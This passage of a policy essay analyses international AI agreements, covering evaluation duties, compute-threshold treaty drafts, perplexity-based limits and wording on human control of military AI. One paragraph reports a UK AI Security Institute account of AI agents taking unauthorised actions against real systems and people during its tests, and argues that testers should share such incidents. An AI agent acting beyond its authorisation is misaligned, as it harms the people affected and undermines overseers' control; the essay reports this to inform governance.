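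Many treaties start slowly, and Uruguay has signed from outside Europe, so it would be unfair to call the convention a failure after two years. It has also produced a practical result in HUDERIA, a voluntary step-by-step method that any country can use to assess an AI system's effects on people's rights. In June 2025 the Council of Europe trained about 100 people from 30 countries to use it. This training may do more to make assessments consistent than Article 16 does.

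### Nine governments and nine companies

The newest agreement is a political declaration from a meeting in Paris on 9 November 2026. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories include Britain, France, Japan, Canada and Sierra Leone, and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The American and Chinese governments did not sign, nor did Google, Meta or xAI.

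Seven of its sentences deal with evaluating models or disclosing the results. A rough measure of their vagueness is the share that contain at least one of the seven core words in the dictionary of vague words, such as "appropriate" and "necessary". Using the dictionary's full list of 54 words could raise this share but not lower it.

| What the sentence is about | Core vague words |
|---|---|
| Establishing a common framework for evaluation | None |
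| Supporting it with technical standards and tools | None |
| Technical cooperation and the role of existing networks | None |
| Publishing non-sensitive findings in a standard format | None |
| What a shared repository could contain | None |
| Complying with safety standards, with independent evaluation | "necessary" |
| Developers' disclosures and their support for outside evaluators | "appropriate", twice |

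Two of the seven sentences (29%) count as hedged. The founding treaties of international organisations averaged 9.3%, and the most heavily hedged of them scored 23.4%. But with only seven sentences, a single word can change the score by 14 points, and one of the two matches is a false positive, because "necessary" describes the trust that independent evaluation should create and does not weaken anyone's duty. Without it, the score is 14%. The dictionary also misses softer phrasing, such as the sentence about what the repository "could" contain.

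Developers make a fairly firm promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, although it doesn't specify when or to whom. Their commitment to outside evaluation is the weakest, because they promise to support it only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that has never allowed outside testing could keep this promise without changing its practices.

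The promise about safety standards is worded much more strictly. Signatories commit to "strict compliance" with rigorous standards, overseen by national authorities and with independent evaluation. But the authorities must first establish or recognise the standards, and few have. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, examined the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that host no leading developer. Outside the EU, they found no binding duty on developers to evaluate their models. Almost none of the official bodies that evaluate AI had the power to act on their findings.

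By contrast, the signatories agree without hedging to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format. This is the easiest of the declaration's evaluation promises to verify, because anyone could check in a year whether all eighteen had published something and whether the formats matched.

When an agreement lets each signatory decide which findings are too sensitive to publish, a company could run twenty evaluations, publish one and claim to have kept its word. Some secrecy is sensible, since a detailed report on how a model helps with biological weapons could help somebody make them. Signatories could limit this discretion by publishing a list of every evaluation they run, with a reason for each result they withhold, so that other governments would at least know what to ask about.

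### How fast a test can age

Governments and companies have good reason to keep particular tests out of an agreement, because tests go out of date extremely fast. ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning in unfamiliar environments. When it launched in March 2026, humans could solve all the environments and leading AI models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026). In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

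If negotiators had chosen this test in March as a warning sign, and agreed that any model scoring above 50% must go to outside experts before release, the rule would have covered no models at first. By November it would have covered the leading ones, but the test could no longer have shown which of two models with perfect scores was more capable. Those eight months are less than a third of the time the Council of Europe's convention has already gone without taking effect.

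A test of whether a model can help make a virus might stay useful for longer than ARC-AGI-3, which does not measure danger, but it would be a mistake to rely on that. A government that had to follow an obsolete list of tests would spend its experts' time on ones that every model passes, and a developer could truthfully say that it had done everything the treaty required.

But the same result also shows the problem with an agreement that leaves the whole testing procedure open. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard setup. If a rule applied to every model that scored above 80%, a developer could avoid it by testing this model with the standard setup. An agreement can leave the choice of test open and still require testers to use the setup that produces a model's highest score.

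### What to fix and what to leave open

Negotiators could write the parts of an evaluation duty that change slowly into the treaty and leave the rest to a technical body, which would update it every few months.

| Decision | In the treaty | For the technical body |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | The uses that bring a system under the duty | A list of current types |
| Which tests | The dangers that testers must look for | The tests themselves |
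| Who runs them | Testers whom the developer neither chooses nor pays | Which testers qualify |
| What result calls for action | A threshold that exists before testing starts | Where the threshold is |
| What action | No release until safeguards pass a second test | How to test the safeguards |
| Who learns the result | All parties, within a fixed number of days | The format, and which details stay secret |

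Under this arrangement, the technical body would replace the outdated test at its next meeting, and developers would owe the same duties to the same testers as before. A vote like the Montreal Protocol's could make the body's updates binding.

Agreements need particularly firm wording on the independence of testers. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve companies had promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. A developer that can edit a report, or drop a tester whose last report it disliked, has most of the control it would have if it ran the test itself.

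The treaty should also require testers to report what goes wrong during a test. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published an account of AI agents taking unauthorised actions against real systems and people during its tests. Schwab and colleagues report that the institute recorded 19 such events in ten evaluation runs. Other testers could use that information immediately, and a government gives up very little by sharing it.

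The obvious candidate for the technical body is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which connects government AI institutes, though China was not a founding member. At their first meeting, in San Francisco in November 2024, members endorsed broad qualities that a risk assessment should have, such as being transparent and reproducible. They have since tested models together and compared methods, but so far they have not agreed on a common set of tests. None of this work obliges a member to run a particular test or accept another member's result, and the Paris Declaration only recognises the role that the network "can play" in making results comparable.

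Giving the network authority over thresholds would be the hardest step. Governments that could not agree on a threshold in a treaty would fight over who sits on the body that sets it, and the United States and China might reject any threshold they could not veto. If so, each state could set its own, provided that it published the threshold before testing and could not raise it after seeing the result. States would still disagree about how much danger was acceptable. But a government that released a model above its own published threshold would have trouble denying it, and other governments could object without first agreeing on what "appropriate" means.

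## Agreements on compute thresholds

A compute threshold is a number of operations used to train an AI model above which a duty or a ban applies. Developers count these in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single calculation such as multiplying two numbers. A compute threshold seems to leave less discretion than any other rule for AI, because two careful testers can disagree about whether a model is dangerous but should be able to agree on how many operations went into training it. For example, a training run of 2 × 10²⁴ operations exceeds a limit of 10²⁴ (a trillion trillion) whatever its developer intended.

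Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can look for. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews recent treaty proposals and finds that most of them use a compute threshold as a first filter. Bigger runs tend to produce more capable models, and more capable models tend to be able to do more harm, but neither is always true.

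The reviewed proposals set thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a 10,000-fold difference. Some of the gap reflects different purposes, since one author may want a reporting requirement and another a ban. But the gap also shows that nobody knows how much training compute makes a model dangerous.

### Where discretion comes back

Governments that agree on a compute threshold must also agree on how to count operations. Chips can do rough arithmetic faster than precise arithmetic. A developer that performed 1.5 × 10²⁴ rough, 8-bit operations could argue that each is worth half a standard 16-bit operation, and report only 0.75 × 10²⁴. Article II of a draft treaty on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would prevent this by requiring states to calculate the total both ways and use the higher one.

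Deciding which computing counts toward a threshold is harder. Developers first train a model to predict text (pretraining), then improve it in later rounds (post-training). The finished model also uses computing power each time it works on a problem. Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers disagree about whether a threshold should include these later stages.

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws on advanced AI mostly assumed that companies would improve models through more pretraining, while the companies were turning to models that reason for longer before they answer. He also suggested that pretraining might be "hitting a wall", which turned out to be wrong, as pretraining improved rapidly again in 2026. But his main point still holds, because a threshold on training compute does not count the compute a model uses to reason, even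 if an hour of reasoning makes a model under the limit much more useful.

The draft treaty counts post-training and gives it a separate, lower limit of 10²³ operations. The same limit covers any further training of a model that existed before the treaty, so a company can't add 9 × 10²³ operations to its best old model in one run. However, ten successive runs of 9 × 10²² operations would add the same amount, and each would be legal unless someone decided that they counted as a single run.

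Signatories can also disagree about exceptions. Under Article IV of the same text, the treaty's executive council can allow training runs above the banned threshold by a two-thirds vote, for purposes such as safety tests, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. Medical technology is a loose category, because a model that can design medicines well may also design poisons well.

Finally, a person or body may have the power to change the compute threshold, which gives them more influence over what states are allowed to build than the negotiators who chose the original figure.

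### A ban above 10²⁴

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed draft. It was written by staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants governments to stop companies from building AI far more capable than people until there is a known way to do it safely. The text on the book's website closely matches this proposal and fills in many details.

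| Operations in a training run | What the treaty requires |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | Nothing |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ | A report before training starts, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | No such run, unless the council has made an exception |

A government reporting a run in the middle band would have to give a new international agency all the training code and supervised access to the data. If the agency does not reply within 30 days, the run can go ahead. But the agency can extend its deadline as often as it likes, and the government can only appeal against excessive delay. The agency can also pause any run that shows "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", and the article does not define "worrisome". The treaty therefore takes a great deal of discretion from states and gives much of it to the agency.

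The draft handles intent more cleverly, by presuming that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. This avoids having to test for superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity and which nobody could safely test. A government can't excuse a banned run by saying it only wanted a better chatbot, just as the Soviet Union couldn't make its radar legal by calling it a satellite tracker.

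Small groups of chips would not be monitored. The limit is equivalent to 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their maximum speed, they would take about two weeks to perform 10²² operations and about four years to perform 10²⁴, so breaking the main ban with an unmonitored cluster would be very slow. But the same chips would reach 10²³ in less than five months, so the limit on improving an old model would be much easier to break in secret.

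An exception would need a two-thirds vote of the executive council. The United States and China would be the only members at first, so either could veto an exception. If a third country joined, any two members could outvote the other. A technical body could move both thresholds so that the rules could keep up with new training methods. Scher and colleagues want few governments to have a say in changes so that the agreement can adapt faster.

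### Oversight instead of a ban

Scholefield and colleagues propose a "conditional" treaty that would let states keep building very large models. For models above a compute threshold, auditors from an international network of government AI institutes would examine the model and the developer's security and decision-making. The network could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

This treaty is much easier for a leading state to accept, but its most important term, "unacceptable", is a matter of judgment. A developer can calculate beforehand whether it will need an audit, but not whether it will pass. Scholefield and colleagues themselves describe the testing of AI models as an immature science, and quote the British institute's view that tests can't yet certify a system as safe. A lot would also depend on whether governments let their own institutes audit their own companies.

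The European Union's AI Act, which is a law rather than a treaty but applies in 27 countries, already has a compute threshold in force. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers may exceed this threshold, but they must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

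A company can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is an exception and does not pose such risks, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or reach make it equally worrying, and it can change the threshold. A change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the council of member governments objects, normally within three months.

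| Instrument | What states keep | What they give up |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues' draft | Existing models and small training runs; for the first two council members, a veto over exceptions | Very large runs, some kinds of research, and secrecy about medium-sized runs |
| Scholefield and colleagues' treaty | The right to build models of any size that pass the audits | The final say on whether a large project continues |
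| EU AI Act | The right to host developers of models of any size | For EU members, the power to decide separately which models need extra care |

The EU can let companies contest its compute threshold because the Commission has legal authority over every company that sells models in Europe. A similar clause between rival states would be far weaker unless they agreed on who would judge the challenges.

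### How a fixed number ages

Researchers keep finding ways to get more out of each operation, so a cap that holds still in numbers becomes looser in practice. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate by Ho and others that the operations needed to reach a given capability fall about threefold each year. If *C* is the cap, *f* is the yearly improvement and *t* is the number of years since signing, then

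- a run at the cap achieves what once took *C* × *fᵗ* operations
- a cap that holds capability constant has to fall to *C* ÷ *fᵗ*

If the cap is 10²⁴ operations and training becomes three times as efficient each year, a legal run after two years can achieve what took 9 × 10²⁴ operations at signing. To hold capability constant, the parties would have to cut the cap to about 1.1 × 10²³ operations.

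The estimate of threefold a year may now be too low, because the study only covered language models up to 2023, before developers began to train models to reason at length. Even for those years, its range was wide. It found that the operations required halved every 5 to 14 months, which is a factor of about 1.8 to 5.3 a year.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of AI capabilities has grown about 90% faster since April 2024 than before. Companies also used far more chips, so this figure isn't an estimate of training efficiency. But if efficiency gains had accelerated by the same proportion, training efficiency would now be improving by a factor of about 8 each year.

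| Yearly improvement | What a run of 10²⁴ achieves after two years, in operations at signing | Cap needed after two years to hold capability constant |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 3.2 × 10²⁴ | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| 3 times | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| 5.3 times | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 × 10²² |
| 8 times (hypothetical) | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²² |

In the last row, the ban threshold would fall almost to the reporting threshold within two years. Even at the threefold rate, it would reach the reporting threshold in a little over four years. By then, a run too small to require a report could produce what the treaty had banned at signing, and 16 unmonitored chips could complete that run in about two weeks.

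Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times their cap. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year, a developer could have trained an equally capable model within the cap by about April 2026.

The price of using AI has also been falling, but it is a poor guide to how fast a training cap should change. A company can cut its prices by buying cheaper chips, running a smaller model or accepting lower profits, none of which changes the number of operations its next training run needs. Lower prices still matter because they let people run a permitted model for longer or run more copies of it, which a cap on training does not limit.

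Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A cap that falls by a third, or even two thirds, every January would be badly out of date for months after a discovery like that.

The treaty would also restrict research that makes training more efficient. This makes sense, because a cap on operations will eventually fail if everyone remains free to improve what an operation can do. The cap is the treaty's most exact rule, since inspectors can count operations. But its success would depend on one of the least exact rules, which requires someone to judge whether an experiment "advances toward" superintelligence.

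### Measuring prediction instead

In 2026 the leading companies began to argue about whether to limit the pace of AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that by July more than 1,200 employees of AI companies had asked the US government to support an international framework for slowing it. Many in the industry thought that a slowdown might be necessary but that no company could risk slowing down alone.

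On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (Pachocki, 2026). Lower scores are better. A model with a perplexity of 2 predicts the next fragment of text with, on average, the same uncertainty as a coin toss.

Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, and OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics once it had fallen to about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. That seems a small change for such a large difference in ability, so negotiators would have to set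 any limit to two or three decimal places.

On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman did not say where to set that limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

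Perplexity has one big advantage over compute as the basis for a limit. If a new method lets a developer reach the same loss with a third of the compute, a compute cap becomes looser but a perplexity limit does not. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who considers perplexity much better than compute alone for this reason.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Loss describes a model as it is after pretraining, before reinforcement learning, the stage in which developers reward the model for good answers. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have about the same loss, 0.904, but the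 Rupture Brief reports that they score 127 and 142.5 on the capability index that Kaplan used.

OpenAI's history supports Kaplan. Mowshowitz points out that the company's pretraining scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the later model was far more capable. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score in 2023 would have permitted nearly all of that progress. Kaplan also worries that a limit on loss would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous.

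Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* roughly estimates that, among downloadable reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rose about 52% as fast as among the best such models overall, with a likely range of 35% to 75%. A cap on perplexity might therefore halve the speed of progress at most. Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to the leading companies' private models, and a company under a cap would presumably put more money into the methods that the cap left open.

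Perplexity also leaves room for discretion that a count of operations does not, because the score depends on the text that the model has to predict. Each company currently uses its own private computer code, and one company's code may be harder to predict than another's, which would make the same model look less capable. Models also divide text into fragments differently. Scoring them per character would remove that second difference, but the companies would still need a common text that no model had seen in training.

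Someone would have to keep that text secret and run the test on each company's most valuable models. A company could still cheat by saving its best data until after the official measurement and calling the rest of the work post-training. Kaplan suggests placing outside evaluators inside the companies, according to The Rupture Brief. That might work between companies in one country, but China and the United States would find it much harder to accept each other's evaluators.

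In a treaty between rivals, perplexity is more useful as a warning that a compute cap is going out of date than as a limit itself. Inspectors can use a data centre's size and power supply to estimate how many operations it could perform, but they can't measure a model's perplexity without its owner's help. A technical body could collect perplexity figures in confidence and use them to judge how quickly the cap was becoming outdated.

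### Three ways to write the number

Suppose a treaty caps training runs at 10²⁴ operations, and training becomes three times as efficient each year. Two years after signing, three developers want to train models. The first plans to use 5 × 10²³ operations with the latest methods, which will achieve what would have taken 4.5 × 10²⁴ at signing. The second has made a surprising discovery and needs only 5 × 10²² to build a system that can do AI research without people. The third wants to use 2 × 10²³ on a harmless translation model.

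| Design | Powerful model, 5 × 10²³ | AI researcher, 5 × 10²² | Translation model, 2 × 10²³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number fixed at 10²⁴ | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Number revised to 1.1 × 10²³ | Banned | Allowed | Banned without an exception |
| 10²⁴ plus a general clause on capability | Depends on what it can do | Banned, if somebody recognises the danger | Allowed |

A fixed compute threshold is the easiest kind to ratify and to judge, because legislatures know exactly what they are approving. It could work well in a treaty that lasts a year or two. After that, leading states have a growing reason to refuse an amendment, because the unchanged cap lets them build more each year without violating the treaty.

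If an expert body can revise the compute threshold, how often it meets matters. Scholefield and colleagues describe one proposal for a meeting in Geneva at least once a year, and an argument by the researchers Heim and Koessler for revision as often as every couple of months. At the threefold annual rate, a cap would in effect rise by about 20% between revisions made every two months, and triple between annual ones.

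States will probably insist on a right to object to revisions, and the design of that right matters more than the experts' timetable. Under the international whaling convention, a government that objects in time is not bound by a new limit. Norway objected to the 1982 ban on commercial whaling and still hunts whales. A similar right in an AI treaty would let the country with the most powerful model exempt itself from a revision meant for it.

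It would be better if an objection sent the revision to a vote of all the parties, as in the EU, where an objection can block an amendment but can't exempt one country from it. The treaty could also lower the cap by a set factor each year unless the parties voted to hold it. A state that wanted looser rules would then have to persuade other parties, whereas under a fixed cap it only has to do nothing. The automatic cuts would sometimes be too large, so the parties would need a quick way to approve the translation model.

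Of these designs, only a general clause on capability could cover the second developer. It might require states to stop and report any training run that produced a system able to do AI research on its own, however few operations the run used. Canfil's experiment with lawyers gives some reason to think that governments would find it hard to argue that a new method fell outside such a clause.

But developers often can't tell what a model can do until they have trained it. Scher and colleagues stress that a treaty has to work before that point, because governments would otherwise have to control how people use a dangerous system as well as how companies build it. A capability clause also needs someone to judge whether a model falls under it, for the same reasons as a duty to test models. Such a clause is a poor replacement for a compute threshold but a useful supplement, just as the general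 ban on chemical weapons supplements the list of chemicals.

For a treaty meant to last, the most promising combination is a compute threshold that falls by default and a short capability clause to cover unexpected developments. This combination also requires governments to accept more rules they have not yet seen than any other would.

### Would anyone accept a cap?

Some critics think no version of such an agreement would work. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that stopping superintelligence would require something like global surveillance, and that even this might fail because superintelligence was becoming cheaper to build and more people were trying to build it. Two of the three now want limits on it, but their new proposal covers a few large companies and doesn't explain how to deal with everyone else.

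Scher and colleagues accept that if training keeps getting more efficient, ordinary home computers will eventually be powerful enough to train dangerous AI. They doubt that governments could monitor these computers and think it would be wrong to try. A compute cap can therefore delay dangerous AI, but it probably can't do so indefinitely unless the ban on research also holds.

Tracking chips and interviewing researchers would also give governments powers they could abuse. Scher and colleagues reply that a company or government that controlled superintelligence would be a far greater threat to freedom. The comparison is fair if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon without an agreement. Someone who expects it to take fifty years would see too little benefit to justify the surveillance.

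Other critics think that a cap could work but that the leading states would never agree to it. A ban at 10²⁴ would stop American companies from training anything close to their current models, and Scher and colleagues concede that the United States would give up its lead. China would give up its chance to overtake. Each country would also worry that the other was cheating, and the R Street Institute considers this danger decisive. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

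Countries outside the council, such as India and France, would have to accept limits, inspections and restrictions on research under rules that the United States and China could change without them. Scher and colleagues expect most to join anyway, in return for security and access to AI, or under the threat of sanctions. But governments that joined under pressure would have less reason to report a hidden data centre.

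Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to accept the whole agreement soon, and propose building up to it in stages, starting with transparency. The reporting threshold could come first, because a state that only has to report its training runs loses little if its rival cheats. Training code would be the hardest thing to obtain, because neither the United States nor China is likely to hand it over at the start. A first agreement could require states to report only the date, place and number of operations of each run, which inspectors could compare with the chips and electricity use they observe.

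## Agreements on military use

Agreements on military uses of AI so far leave each state to decide almost everything that matters. The subject is more sensitive than reporting the date and size of training runs, which reveals little about a country's armed forces. Many AI agreements avoid it. The Council of Europe's convention, for example, excludes national defence.

### Why governments want the most freedom here

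Secrecy is part of the reason. Anyone who learns how a weapon recognises a tank can also learn how to hide a tank from it, so an army that let foreign inspectors examine its targeting software would be helping its enemies.

Governments also fear that restraint would lose them battles. In Ukraine, both armies jam the radio links between drones and their pilots. A drone that can finish an attack by itself may still hit its target after the link fails, while one that needs a person's approval until the last moment will probably miss. A country that accepted a strict rule requiring such approval would be at a disadvantage against an enemy that had not accepted it.

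Even if both countries accepted the rule, neither could easily check on the other, because inspectors can't see from outside what a weapon's software does. Changing one setting could let a drone that waits for a person's approval attack without it. Reading the code would help only if inspectors knew that the army would use the same code in a war. If this leaves only a 5% chance of detecting a breach, a penalty of 20 amounts to an expected loss of at most 1, which will not deter a government that gains 10 by cheating.

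Russia and the United States, among others, also argue that existing law is enough and no new rules are needed, according to ThePrint. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, already forbids attacks on civilians with any weapon. This supports their argument as far as the results of an attack are concerned, but the law has no explicit rule on how much a person must do when a machine chooses the target.

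### Three ways to put a person in charge

Most proposals for a rule on human control of weapons use one of three phrases. Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced "meaningful human control" in 2013. The US Defense Department has required since 2012 that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Negotiators at the United Nations in Geneva have mostly used "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

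The United States has resisted the Geneva wording. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* reports that in March 2026 the American delegation rejected the term "human control" altogether and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

All of these phrases are vague, some more than others. Suppose an army sets up a system beside a road near the front line. The system selects vehicles it classifies as military and shows each to an officer, who has 15 seconds to press a veto button. If she does nothing, the system fires.

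| Wording | A reading under which the system fails | A reading under which it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | The officer must understand each target and its surroundings | She can stop any attack |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Somebody must judge each target | A commander judged where and when to switch the system on |
| Context-appropriate human judgement and control | So close to a road that civilians use, somebody must check each target | Limits on the area and the hours are enough |
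| Good faith human judgement and care | The officer must make an honest effort to check | She honestly trusted the system |

The permissive reading of "meaningful human control" is hard to defend, because campaigners adopted the word "meaningful" to rule out cases where a person presses a button, or fails to press one, because a computer suggested it. The system could still meet the standard if the officer had a clear live picture and only one vehicle to look at.

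The American phrase can be read in almost any way. US officials have said that the right level of judgment depends on the weapon and its task, and that it need not mean manual control. By that reading, the army could remove the veto button and still comply. The policy may also change. 谭 (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, relays a Washington Post report that in June 2026 President Trump ordered a revision within 90 days. The government had not published one by late September.

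The Geneva phrase does not specify when people must exercise control. In 2025 the chair of the talks asked governments whether people could exercise it "in a more indirect manner", for instance before the system selects a target, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. One good reason to allow this is missile defence. Warships have carried guns that shoot down incoming missiles automatically for decades, and a ship could be hit if an officer had to approve each shot. But a government that decides what the context is can usually also decide how much control that context requires, and an army that wants to fire along a road near a village may treat the road as open desert.

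None of the four phrases determines what happens when vehicles appear faster than the officer can check them. Suppose one appears every 5 seconds for ten minutes and she needs the full 15 seconds to check each one. She can check 40 of the 120, and the system attacks the other 80 without anyone checking them. If it misidentifies 5% of vehicles, about 4 of those 80 attacks are mistakes.

A rule that the system may fire only at targets a person has approved would prevent the 4 mistaken attacks, but also 76 attacks on real military vehicles. It would be much clearer than a rule that relies on adjectives such as "meaningful" or "appropriate". But it would also put an army at a serious disadvantage in the kind of battle it most fears losing, which helps to explain why governments prefer the vaguer wording.

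### An exact definition that covers almost nothing

A precisely worded rule can still be weak. A position paper that China submitted to the Geneva talks in April 2018 listed five basic characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons.

| Characteristic | What it means | The roadside system |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | It carries enough explosive, or other means, to kill | Yes |
| Autonomy | No person intervenes or has control at any point in the task | No, because the officer can intervene |
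| Impossible to terminate | Nobody can stop it once it has started | No |
| Indiscriminate effect | It kills and maims regardless of conditions and targets | No |
| Evolution | It learns by itself and exceeds what people expected | No |

The most natural reading of the list is that a weapon must meet all five conditions. The roadside system meets one, and would meet two if the army removed the officer. Any weapon with an off switch would still fall outside the definition. It is hard to imagine a general buying a weapon that met all five, since nobody could stop it and it might well kill his own soldiers. The laws of war already prohibit indiscriminate weapons.

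Each extra condition in a definition makes the category smaller. If half of all autonomous weapons had each of five characteristics, independently of the others, only one in 32 would have all five. China could therefore call in 2018 for a ban on weapons with all five without giving up any it was likely to want. It also said the ban should cover only use, which would have left it free to develop them.

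China kept the five characteristics in a 2022 paper but now used them to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, while "acceptable" ones remained under human control and could be stopped at any time. This is slightly more informative because it states what a lawful system should look like. But a weapon that humans cannot control but can switch off seems to belong in neither group.

In September 2026 China went along with a much wider definition of lethal autonomous weapons. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that nearly 130 countries had agreed on the text containing it. China could have blocked that text. The definition depends on what a system can do without a person, and does not require the system to be unstoppable or indiscriminate. This is a real shift in what China will discuss, but it does not commit China to a wider ban, because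 the text defines these weapons without prohibiting them.

### A declaration and three summits

The United States took a different approach in February 2023, when it proposed a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy. Governments that endorse it say that they should, among other things, review the legality of their military AI, train the people who use it, test it, and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. More than 50 governments have endorsed it, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, but China, Russia and India have not.

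The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy isn't binding, and the word "appropriate" qualifies several of its main measures. The February draft contained a promise to keep people in control of every action critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons, but the version that governments endorsed in November left it out. Most of what remained was already US policy. Smaller armies with no AI policy may have learned something useful from the declaration.

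A series of international summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) has produced similar texts.

| Summit | Text | Governments that endorsed it | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to action | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for action | 61 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Twenty principles | 35 of the 85 attending | No | No |

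The call to action in The Hague contained little that anyone could object to, but Israel attended and did not sign it. The Dutch hosts had not invited Russia. China declined to sign the somewhat more detailed text in Seoul and gave little public explanation. The principles in A Coruña covered human responsibility for weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and testing. The Dutch defence minister described the problem there as a prisoner's dilemma, because governments want responsible rules but don't want to restrict themselves while their rivals move fast.

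Endorsements fell only partly because the texts became more concrete. Some delegations in A Coruña were uneasy about that, even though nothing in the text was binding. But delegates also blamed the strained relations between the United States and its European allies, which made some governments reluctant to sign anything. The American refusal had even less to do with wording, since the Trump administration had also declined to endorse the much vaguer statement from the Paris AI summit a year earlier.

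### What Washington and Beijing have told each other

The United States and China have had more success in private. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put this in writing.

The 2024 statement is clear, but it covers less than the promise removed from the Political Declaration, because that promise also applied to actions that inform the decision. An AI system could wrongly report incoming missiles and leave a president three minutes to respond. This would not violate the 2024 statement, because the president would still make the decision. Neither government seems to have wanted a computer to launch its missiles, so the 2024 commitment was easy to make. It may matter more if one of them is later tempted to change its mind.

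In November 2026, after talks between Presidents Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026). No written statement from the talks includes that agreement. In China's account, which Catherine Thorbecke quotes in *The AI arms race has a new front*, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". This aim is broader, and it leaves unclear whether China thinks it made the promise Bessent described.

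A spoken promise can legally bind a state. In 1919 Norway's foreign minister, Nils Claus Ihlen, told a Danish diplomat that Norway would make no difficulties over Denmark's claim to Greenland. Norway later occupied part of the island, and in 1933 the Permanent Court of International Justice ruled that Ihlen's words had bound it. But Ihlen had written down what he said, and Norway did not deny it. There is no agreed record from Shenzhen, so a court would struggle to establish what the two presidents promised or whether they meant it to be binding, and neither country is likely to let a court hear the case.

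Unwritten promises have also worked without a court to enforce them. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, the United States privately agreed to remove its missiles from Turkey but refused to put the promise in writing. It removed them within about six months. The Soviet Union knew what the United States had promised to do and roughly when, and it could check whether the missiles were gone.

The promise Bessent described has none of these advantages. It covers thousands of decisions a day for as long as both countries have armies, and neither can watch the other make them. "Involved" is also looser than any of the phrases in Geneva, because it describes the officer beside the road even for the 80 vehicles she never looks at.

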